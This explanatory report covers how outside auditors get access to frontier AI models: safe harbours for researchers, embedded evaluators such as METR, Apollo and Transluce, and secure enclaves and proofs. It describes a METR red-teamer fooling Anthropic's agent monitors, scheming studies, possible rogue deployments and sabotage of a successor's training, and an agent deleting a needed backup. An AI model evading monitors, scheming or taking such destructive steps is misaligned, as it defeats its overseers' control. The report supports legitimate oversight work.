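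Sabotage by a model can mean scoring badly on purpose or damaging the work it is given. Brundage and colleagues place the search for deliberate underperformance at AAL-2, where auditors can use the model's internals. The damage a model could do also depends on its permissions inside the company and who checks its work, so auditors need to examine the company too. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's own sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

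Even complete access to the weights would not show whether a company followed its own safety policy. To check this, auditors need release checklists, decision records and interviews with staff. They also need to repeat some of the company's tests to confirm that it ran them as described. At AAL-3 they would also search records of computing power for undisclosed training runs.

Most of this last group of material would be of little use to someone trying to copy a model. Decision records, such as meeting minutes, may embarrass a company or reveal its plans, but they can't be used to train a rival model. So although the fear of distillation is a reason to protect traces and logprobs, it is a poor reason to refuse an auditor who asks how the company decided to release a model.

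### Protecting researchers whom no company has chosen

Deeper access helps only the auditors whom a company lets in. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued for protecting independent researchers as well. The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the work outsiders do to find flaws, such as jailbreaking (getting a model to bypass its safeguards). As far as Longpre and colleagues knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, who had found that its model had a "visual plagiarism problem".

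Researchers whose accounts are suspended can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, as well as the account they need for other work. Longpre et al. describe researchers who chose tamer subjects or shared results only with close contacts because they did not know what the companies would tolerate. These examples come from informal discussions among colleagues, and Longpre et al. acknowledge that they leave out people who gave up on such research or never started.

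Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. These rules usually require researchers to report a flaw privately and wait about 90 days before publishing the details. Without this promise, a company could try to sue under US laws against computer hacking and the circumvention of copy protection. The second is a technical safe harbour, under which a company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts and would reinstate any that it suspended wrongly. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith, whereas Meta and Anthropic reserved that judgment for themselves at the time. OpenAI extended its existing protections to academic research on model safety after it saw an early draft of the proposal.

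The distillation campaigns have made the technical promise riskier. A court can decide afterwards whether someone acted in good faith, and a copier would fail that test. But if a company waits before closing a suspicious account, it cannot take back the answers a copier has already collected.

Another proposal by Longpre and colleagues suits this problem better. Universities, non-profit organisations or a public body such as the US National AI Research Resource would approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse. Meta has similarly given academics access to social media data through the University of Michigan. A company could still pick a handful of partners and leave out its critics, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge.

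A safe harbour protects people who test products already on sale. It does not require companies to reveal anything new, so it is much easier to reconcile with secrecy than a demand for published traces. However, Longpre and colleagues also report that researchers often need the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, a version of the model from before its safety training, and a version that does not change during a study. If companies gave all of that to many people, copiers would probably get it too.

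### Reporting flaws and repeating tests

Researchers who find a flaw in an AI model often don't know whom to tell. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a plan by 34 authors for a standard report and a central office to receive it. Researchers would state in the report how to reproduce the flaw, which of the company's policies it violates and how often it appears. The office would send the report to every affected company and, after a delay, to the public. The same flaw often affects several companies' models, so early publication would expose those that had not fixed it.

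Reports from outside researchers can also help companies prevent others from copying their models. When outside researchers told OpenAI in August 2026 about a weakness in its encrypted reasoning, OpenAI said that other developers' models had the same weakness. A central office could have alerted all of those developers. A company that punishes everyone who probes its hidden reasoning may lose such warnings.

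Wider access also lets other groups repeat a test. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no company had published reproducible evaluations of how well its safeguards worked. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to a model after its developer replaces it, so that others can check earlier results and developers cannot report only their best runs. Brundage and colleagues want a large pool of qualified auditors, partly because different auditors use different methods.

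If three groups each had a 60% chance of finding a flaw and worked independently, the chance that all of them would miss it would be about 6%, compared with 40% for a single group. But groups that rely on the same public benchmarks and the same black-box access tend to miss the same flaws, so adding testers does not remove the need to give some of them deeper access.

### How measures against copying affect other people

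Companies' terms of use are the oldest obstacle. Longpre and Appel point out that bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", if read broadly, can discourage safety research. For example, a researcher who wants to measure how often a model gives dangerous advice has to send it many prompts automatically.

OpenAI began enforcing secrecy about o1's reasoning soon after releasing the model. In September 2024, days after the release, Ars Technica reported that the company was emailing users who had asked the model about its reasoning and threatening to withdraw their access. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, who managed generative AI bug bounty programmes at Mozilla, complained that the warning got in the way of safety research.

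Anthropic now relies more on automatic classifiers, which rarely block an ordinary customer by mistake. But a researcher studying how Claude describes its own reasoning may send 10,000 requests of the kind the classifiers are meant to catch. The classifiers could block most of them, and Anthropic might count few of those blocks as errors. Repeated attempts also lead to tighter usage limits, and safety testing often consists of trying many versions of the same attack.

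Researchers may also have to pay for these failures. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that Anthropic charges for some requests that its systems block before Claude responds. According to 许, Anthropic acknowledges that this affects legitimate users who trigger a safeguard by mistake. The charge is meant to make repeated attacks expensive, but a well-funded copier can afford it more easily than a graduate student can.

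O’Shei argues that customers who run AI agents need to read the reasoning tokens they pay for in order to supervise long automated tasks, because the trace often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old files, and the agent writes in its trace that the backup folder looks unused and can go too. A supervisor who read that sentence could stop the agent in time, but one who saw only a summary such as "cleaning up old files" would have no warning.

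O'Shei offers this as a user's opinion, without data, and accepts that traces are not always reliable. OpenAI's research on monitoring traces supports the general point. The developer can still read the hidden traces and watch for misconduct, but only the customer knows that the backup folder matters.

### The companies' reply and the state of research programmes

The companies have good reason to suspect that some people who ask for research access are not researchers. Copiers had used Anthropic's security research programmes to open fraudulent accounts, so the company tightened its checks on those programmes in February 2026. Companies also can't reliably tell researchers from copiers by the number of requests they send. A study of a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 answers needs several thousand prompts, while the copiers OpenAI caught in July 2026 sent an average of four per user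 over two days.

Summaries may not meet researchers' needs. Anthropic's and Google's 2025 statements about the demand for raw traces concerned their customers. Someone following the steps of a calculation can probably manage with a summary, but a researcher who suspects a model of concealing its intentions needs the trace's exact words.

Special programmes could give researchers access that ordinary customers do not get. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that these programmes often did not notify unsuccessful applicants, and that researchers believed knowing someone at the company helped. They also criticised the programmes' limited funding and dependence on the companies. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few had early or privileged access.

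When Anthropic announced its stricter checks, it did not disclose how many honest researchers the checks excluded or whether the researchers it accepts can read raw traces. It could publish both without helping copiers.

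## The case for full access for a few evaluators under contract

A company may be unable to tell which of its customers are researchers and which are trying to copy its model, but it can check the backgrounds of a few evaluators and have them work inside the company. These evaluators see much of what the company's own staff see and publish their conclusions, while the secret material stays on the company's computers. Anthropic, OpenAI and METR all favour some version of this approach.

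### Why let a few outsiders in

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic says evaluators with deep access can study this information and give the public "evidence and reasoned conclusions" instead. It wants them to understand its systems about as well as it does.

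One of METR's findings shows how an evaluator can use secret information to reach a conclusion that is safe to publish. Monitoring a model's reasoning traces works only if the model has to write its reasoning down. Whether a model could think at length without writing depends on its architecture, which companies keep secret. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR information about the architecture of their most capable models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that none of these models can carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without producing a reasoning trace. Publishing this result gives the public important information about whether monitoring can work while revealing very little to a rival about how to build such a model.

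Evaluators can also test internal systems that customers never use. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat. METR's *Updates* lists a similar exercise at OpenAI in October 2026, in which a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found a number of new vulnerabilities in three weeks.

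Bringing evaluators inside also lets them test models earlier. Until recently, companies often gave outsiders only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before the public can. For example, a model might sabotage the training of its successor. Apollo argues that tests of the final model could not have caught failures such as the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

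OpenAI's offer is narrower. It gives assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with engineers, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training).

A company takes some risk with every outsider it admits, and METR (2026) described two of its own security incidents as near-misses. But a company can watch a few named people on its own equipment much more closely than it can watch thousands of anonymous accounts.

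### How access grew

Companies have shared models with selected evaluators for years. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a March 2023 evaluation of GPT-4 and Claude as the group's first partnership with developers. OpenAI says it has supported outside testing of unreleased models since the launch of GPT-4.

In 2025, evaluators received more revealing material. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers, and tested training meant to prevent it. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, the study relied heavily on access to the models' chains of thought. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report that October, it saw unredacted internal documents, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. For a similar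 review in March 2026, METR (2026) received a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public version leaves out.

In each of these reviews, METR checked an argument that Anthropic had written about its own models. In November 2025, METR announced a plan to make its own regular assessments of whether the industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its AI systems (METR, 2025).

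### METR's pilot and the silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the first of these assessments, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw reasoning traces, and answered questions about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their secrets METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report.

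METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. In its progress report, METR says the depth of its access and the breadth of its analysis allowed it to state a limit on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects".

The companies had no right to approve the public report, although some of METR's earlier agreements had required such approval for its evaluations. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor changes in response, to correct or add information.

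The companies did have another way to avoid bad publicity. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot silently for any reason. It could have read METR's private report about it, disliked the findings and withdrawn without METR telling the public. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. The option may also have influenced METR's work on the companies that stayed, since METR knew throughout that any of them could leave.

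Companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted this only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started to receive the employee-like access.

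Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

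The developer can still redact what the evaluator publishes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) opens with the terms, under which Anthropic may remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR may then tell readers that Anthropic did so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. This is an improvement on the pilot, in which METR used its own judgment about which redactions to mention. The right to disclose redactions mattered almost at once, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

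METR had begun work on that assessment two months before the public announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. That is roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. Outside evaluators had far less time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, under a week, but 28 weeks is still a small effort for examining a large company.

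Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, warned that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, not just access, EconoTimes reports.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four organisations with different tasks.

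Apollo Research is investigating whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work within the company for four months. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can choose what to look for. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating).

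Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will analyse activity inside OpenAI's models to help monitor and correct training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment, but also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests that the company values its independence.

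Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the pilot's terms more fully than public descriptions of the other agreements list theirs. In the table, "unconfirmed" marks terms that the contracts may settle privately or that the parties may have explained elsewhere.

| | METR's pilot with four companies | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR and Goodfire at OpenAI |
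|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | METR staff; covered one month | Six people; end date unconfirmed | Six people; four months | Number unconfirmed; six weeks from early December 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Models and records | Most capable internal models; non-public information on abilities, use and monitoring | Internal tools and systems, almost as for Anthropic's own risk team | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | METR: checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run. Goodfire: training runs |
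| Raw traces | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Activations or other internals | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Not among the published terms | Goodfire: yes. METR: unconfirmed |
| Place of work | Unconfirmed | Anthropic's offices | Inside OpenAI | OpenAI's offices, on its devices | Goodfire: inside OpenAI. METR: unconfirmed |
| Redaction right | Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves | Any non-public information; METR may say so | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
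| Power to delay publication | None over the public report; one week's notice | No veto; power to delay unconfirmed | OpenAI can request a delay | OpenAI sees the report first and can request a delay | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Payment | None | None; free tokens | Unconfirmed | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | METR: none. Goodfire: unconfirmed |
| Who can end it | Any company could leave silently before approving disclosures | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Not among the published terms | Unconfirmed |

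Some of OpenAI's terms limit what the public can learn. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it cannot publish any results about that model. The public report will cover only released models, although Apollo Research expects some of the most severe risks to come from internal use. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users, it can tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings.

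Apollo Research also agreed to publish what it learns from employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If it finds nothing and OpenAI declines, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't report the engineer's remark. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that only its employees could provide.

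Both evaluators negotiated the right to describe such limits, a practice Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will tell readers what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI decides on each request for more access, and Transluce can appeal to executives and then to the board committee.

None of this amounts to the access METR has at Anthropic. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz welcomes the four choices but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which may well be true, since the accord calls for less. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

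### The comparison with bank examiners

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing embedded evaluators to the "supervisors" whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison fits the daily work. Examiners at the largest US banks spend long periods on site, reading internal records and talking to staff, so they see how the bank normally operates as well as what it prepares for an inspection. Banks accept this even though their records contain many commercial secrets.

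The comparison fails because METR lacks a bank examiner's legal powers. US law entitles federal examiners to look into all of a national bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. Their agency can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives, and the bank can't send the examiners away. METR can see and publish only what Anthropic has agreed to. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. If METR found something alarming, it could warn Anthropic and, within the limits of its contract, the public, but it could not order the company to do anything.

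Bank examiners also report to a public authority that can see everything they saw, and a bank could not refuse to give its regulator that information. By contrast, when a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic in November 2026 about the redactions in METR's report, the company's head of UK and Ireland replied that it could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026).

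METR does tell the public more than a bank examiner does, though. US bank regulators keep most examination findings confidential, including each bank's overall rating, whereas METR publishes its conclusions even when they are awkward for the company.

Bank examiners also have established rules to apply, such as a legal minimum for a bank's capital. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because the companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If so, an evaluator's report rests largely on the evaluator's judgment, and outsiders who can't see the evidence can't learn from it how to set better standards.

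Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial answer, in which the developer would commit to specific safety claims and evaluators would try to verify or disprove them. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this plan. One claim it will test is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single well-documented attempt would disprove this claim, but confirming it is harder because an evaluator may have missed an attempt.

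A contract could give an evaluator some of an examiner's security. It could run for several years, require the company to explain publicly if it ended the work early, and let the evaluator take disputes to someone outside management. Transluce's route to the board committee partly provides the last of these. But an evaluator would still depend on the company to sign and renew the contract.

### Dependence on the companies' goodwill

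METR acknowledges this dependence in its report on the pilot, where it says its work relies on "developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies" and that this influenced what it did. The need to maintain these relationships was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it led METR to challenge fairly few redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies, though readers might have found them useful.

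METR also acknowledges, in a statement Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from this work, and that METR is too small for it in any case.

Money is a smaller problem. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and says it cannot take donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably manage without the free tokens it gets from the companies. But only the company that owns an unreleased model or internal records can give METR access to them. A reader who commented on METR's summary of the pilot wrote that "the evaluator needs the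 relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

METR replies that it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these pressures. It calls the pilot "an excellent step forward" and says that future assessments, by METR or anyone else, should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. METR's later agreement with Anthropic moves toward such standards by allowing METR to disclose that the company made redactions.

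METR's published work also gives some evidence of its independence. In November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but wrote that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. When Anthropic planned to revise an earlier risk report that METR had already reviewed, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended that readers use the original.

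These disagreements arose when METR and Anthropic both thought the immediate danger was low. A harder test would come if an evaluator concluded that a company should delay a valuable model. The company would then have the strongest reasons to limit access, and the evaluator would have to weigh reporting bluntly against the risk of losing access to the next model. The terms Transluce has published do not oblige OpenAI to act on any finding. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

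Publicity gives the evaluators some protection. During the pilot, a company could leave without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic and OpenAI have now announced their evaluators by name, and either would face questions if it suddenly ended METR's on-site access. But a company could reduce an evaluator's access gradually, by answering requests slowly or approving fewer of them. Transluce's promise to publish what OpenAI refused would help readers notice this, if other evaluators secure the same right.

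## The case for technical tools that let auditors test without seeing secrets

Contracts let a company share its secrets with a few people it trusts, but some engineers think auditors could often test models without seeing those secrets. An auditor who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous answers needs an accurate figure and a reason to believe it, but may not need the model's weights or reasoning traces. If software ran the auditor's test on the hidden model and released only an agreed result, the company would have less reason to refuse the test, even if the auditor was a critic.

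OpenMined, a nonprofit founded in 2017, builds software called PySyft for this purpose. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine outside scrutiny will need simpler bureaucratic procedures and technical infrastructure that scales. It cites OpenMined's work with Anthropic, the UK government's institute and the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

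### Secrets on both sides

Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a test loses much of its value once the company has seen the questions. The company could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that current arrangements neglect auditors' need for secrecy.

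They define the problem with sets. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and $R_E$ the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. $P_E$ and $R_M$ are the same things with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when

$$P_M\cap R_E\neq\varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad P_E\cap R_M\neq\varnothing$$

Each side needs something the other wants to hide. In an audit of a model's knowledge of biological weapons, for example, the auditor needs to run the weights, which the company keeps secret. The company, in turn, may want to see the auditor's secret questions to check that the auditor isn't trying to copy the model.

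Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, such as those that government experts write about weapons or cyberattacks. Even the scoring method can be sensitive, because a company that knows the method can tune its model to score well without making it safer. Concern about exposure has already limited testing. OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on a "semi-private" portion of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, and not on the fully private portion. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of keeping questions secret when they pass through the company's servers.

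Engineers have three main methods for testing a hidden model, and they protect the two sides to different degrees.

| Method | What happens | Does the auditor see the weights? | Does the company see the questions? | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | The company runs approved analyses and returns limited results | No | Usually | The company's account of what it ran |
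| Secure enclave | Protected hardware runs the test on encrypted material from both sides | No | No | The chip makers and the physical security of the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The company runs the model and proves that it did so correctly | No | Yes, if the company computes the answers itself | The cryptography and the checking software |

### Structured access

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines what outside researchers would need from a structured-access interface. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls the most permissive version "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters.

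Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. The auditor uploads 2,000 labelled statements and chooses a layer of the model. The company's server feeds the statements to the model and records the activations at that layer. It then trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict the labels from the activations for 1,500 of the statements, and tests the probe on the other 500. The auditor receives the probe's accuracy but not the activations.

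The company reveals much less by sharing the accuracy figure than by sharing the activations. If the layer produces 8,000 numbers for each token and the server stores each number in 16 bits, the activations for a single token take up 128,000 bits. The accuracy figure is a whole number of correct answers out of 500, which takes up about nine bits.

Other analyses can work the same way. An auditor can ask the server to add a chosen pattern to the model's activations, such as one linked to caution, and report how much the answers change. For a fine-tuning test, the auditor uploads training examples, and the server trains a temporary copy of the model on them, tests it, returns the scores and deletes the copy.

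Under structured access, the auditor has to trust that the company ran the requested analysis on the right model, and the company usually sees the auditor's data. An interface that accepts only a fixed list of analyses also excludes any method the company has not thought of or does not like.

### How little a useful result can reveal

Tlaie and Farrell treat input privacy and output privacy as separate problems. Input privacy means keeping the raw material hidden while the software runs, and output privacy means making sure the result does not reveal it.

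Suppose an auditor tests a model on 200 yes-or-no items and receives only the number it passed. There are 201 possible results, from 0 to 200, so the number can carry at most

$$\log_2(201)\approx 7.65\ \text{bits}$$

One bit can record the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the software also reported which of the 200 items the model passed, the result could carry up to 200 bits. The total alone is still useful. If the model passes 150 items, the auditor can estimate its pass rate on questions of that kind at 75%, give or take about six percentage points.

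If the auditor reads 10,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, they see ten million tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token could carry up to 15.6 bits, for a total of up to 156 million bits. The true figure is lower because much of the text is predictable, but a copier could still train a model on those transcripts, which they couldn't do with only the number 150.

A cap on the size of a result does not control what information the result contains. A dishonest auditor could write a test program that ignores the questions, counts the model's layers and reports that count as the number of passes. A model with 120 layers would "pass" 120 items, and a rival would learn a detail of its architecture from fewer than eight bits. Extracting the weights this way is impractical, because a model with 400 billion parameters stored at four bits each would take about 200 billion runs. But many commercially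 valuable facts are short enough to fit within the cap, so the company has to inspect the test program as well as limit its output.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave hides code and data even from the operator of the machine that runs them. The company and the auditor first agree on a test program and load it into the enclave. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the loaded software, which would change if anyone altered the program. It then signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the program it approved. The company then sends its model and the auditor sends the test questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and erases the rest.

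OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute rehearsed this procedure in 2024, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The rehearsal used GPT-2, an old and public OpenAI model, in place of Claude, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. Anthropic and the institute each supplied a mock version of their material, with invented contents in the same format. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test program, and both organisations reviewed the code and the rules for running it and for its inputs and outputs. After they approved it, the program ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

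The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The computer took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the material, run the test and return the result. Trask and colleagues reported a slowdown of under 5% from the GPU enclave. They concluded that the main delay came from people agreeing on what to run.

The rehearsal showed that two organisations could carry out the procedure, but neither had a real secret to protect. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would not accept for its own models. Both sides reviewed the test program, so the procedure hid the auditor's questions but not the auditor's method. Bucknall and colleagues think some evaluators will need to hide their methods too.

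Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues extended the idea in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside an enclave. The design also lets users verify that the model they are talking to complies with the audit. Llama's weights are public, so this test, too, involved no real company secret.

Google was the first to put a proprietary model through such a test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot on 27 August. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested it with its own prompts. Neither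 tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. Google had previously protected outside testers' prompts with contracts and a policy of not logging them.

This is much stronger evidence than the 2024 rehearsal because both sides had something to lose. But Flash-Lite was a small, inexpensive model about a year old, and Google had less at stake than it would with its most capable model.

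Hiding the prompts also makes distillation harder for a company to detect, because its classifiers can't work on prompts it can't read. If the approved program returned every response in full, a dishonest auditor could collect training data unobserved. The company therefore depends on limiting the output and knowing who the auditor is.

### How far to trust the hardware

Trask and colleagues list several kinds of attack that have defeated earlier enclaves, including side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes. They argue that these failures helped the technology mature. But they also warn that when a large model runs on many chips at once, the timing of messages between the chips could leak details of the model, a problem that a test of GPT-2 would not have exposed.

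*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, warns that enclaves typically give limited protection against sophisticated attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. This matters for Google's pilot because the auditors were hiding their questions from Google, and the enclave ran in Google's own cloud, in buildings the company controlled.

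Trask and colleagues argue that the parties don't have to trust the owner of the cloud, since attestation reveals any change to the software. Attestation protects well against a dishonest administrator, but less well against an engineer who attaches a probe to the machine. To guard against probes, the parties could use a third party's data centre and keep the machines in cases that record any attempt to open them. The company would then have to send its encrypted weights off its premises, which it may consider riskier than letting a contracted evaluator into its offices.

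*AViD Workshop 2026* notes that current enclaves are also typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. These are the models auditors most want to test. Companies have their own reasons to solve this problem. Anthropic has outlined a system called confidential inference, which would use similar technology to protect its weights and its users' data, though it described this as an early sketch. If companies ran their ordinary services this way, auditors could use the same machines at little extra cost.

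### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The company publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights. The company cannot later substitute other weights without detection, and nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint. When the company runs the model, it produces a proof that the committed weights generated the answer. Anyone with the fingerprint, the answer and the proof can check the claim.

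A short proof can cover billions of calculations because its encoding spreads the effects of any mistake. In simplified form, the company writes the whole calculation as a long table of numbers that must obey fixed rules, and encodes the table so that one wrong step corrupts a large share of the entries. The checker tests a few entries at random. If a false calculation corrupted half the entries, 40 random tests would all miss the corruption about once in a trillion attempts. The company also mixes random numbers into the table so that the tested entries reveal nothing about the weights.

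Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues used such proofs for audits in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). In their system, ZkAudit, the company commits to its training data as well as its weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask, for instance, whether the data contains a particular copyrighted image, and get an answer with a proof that it is correct. The researchers demonstrated ZkAudit on simple recommendation systems and image classifiers, which are far smaller than current language models. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture.

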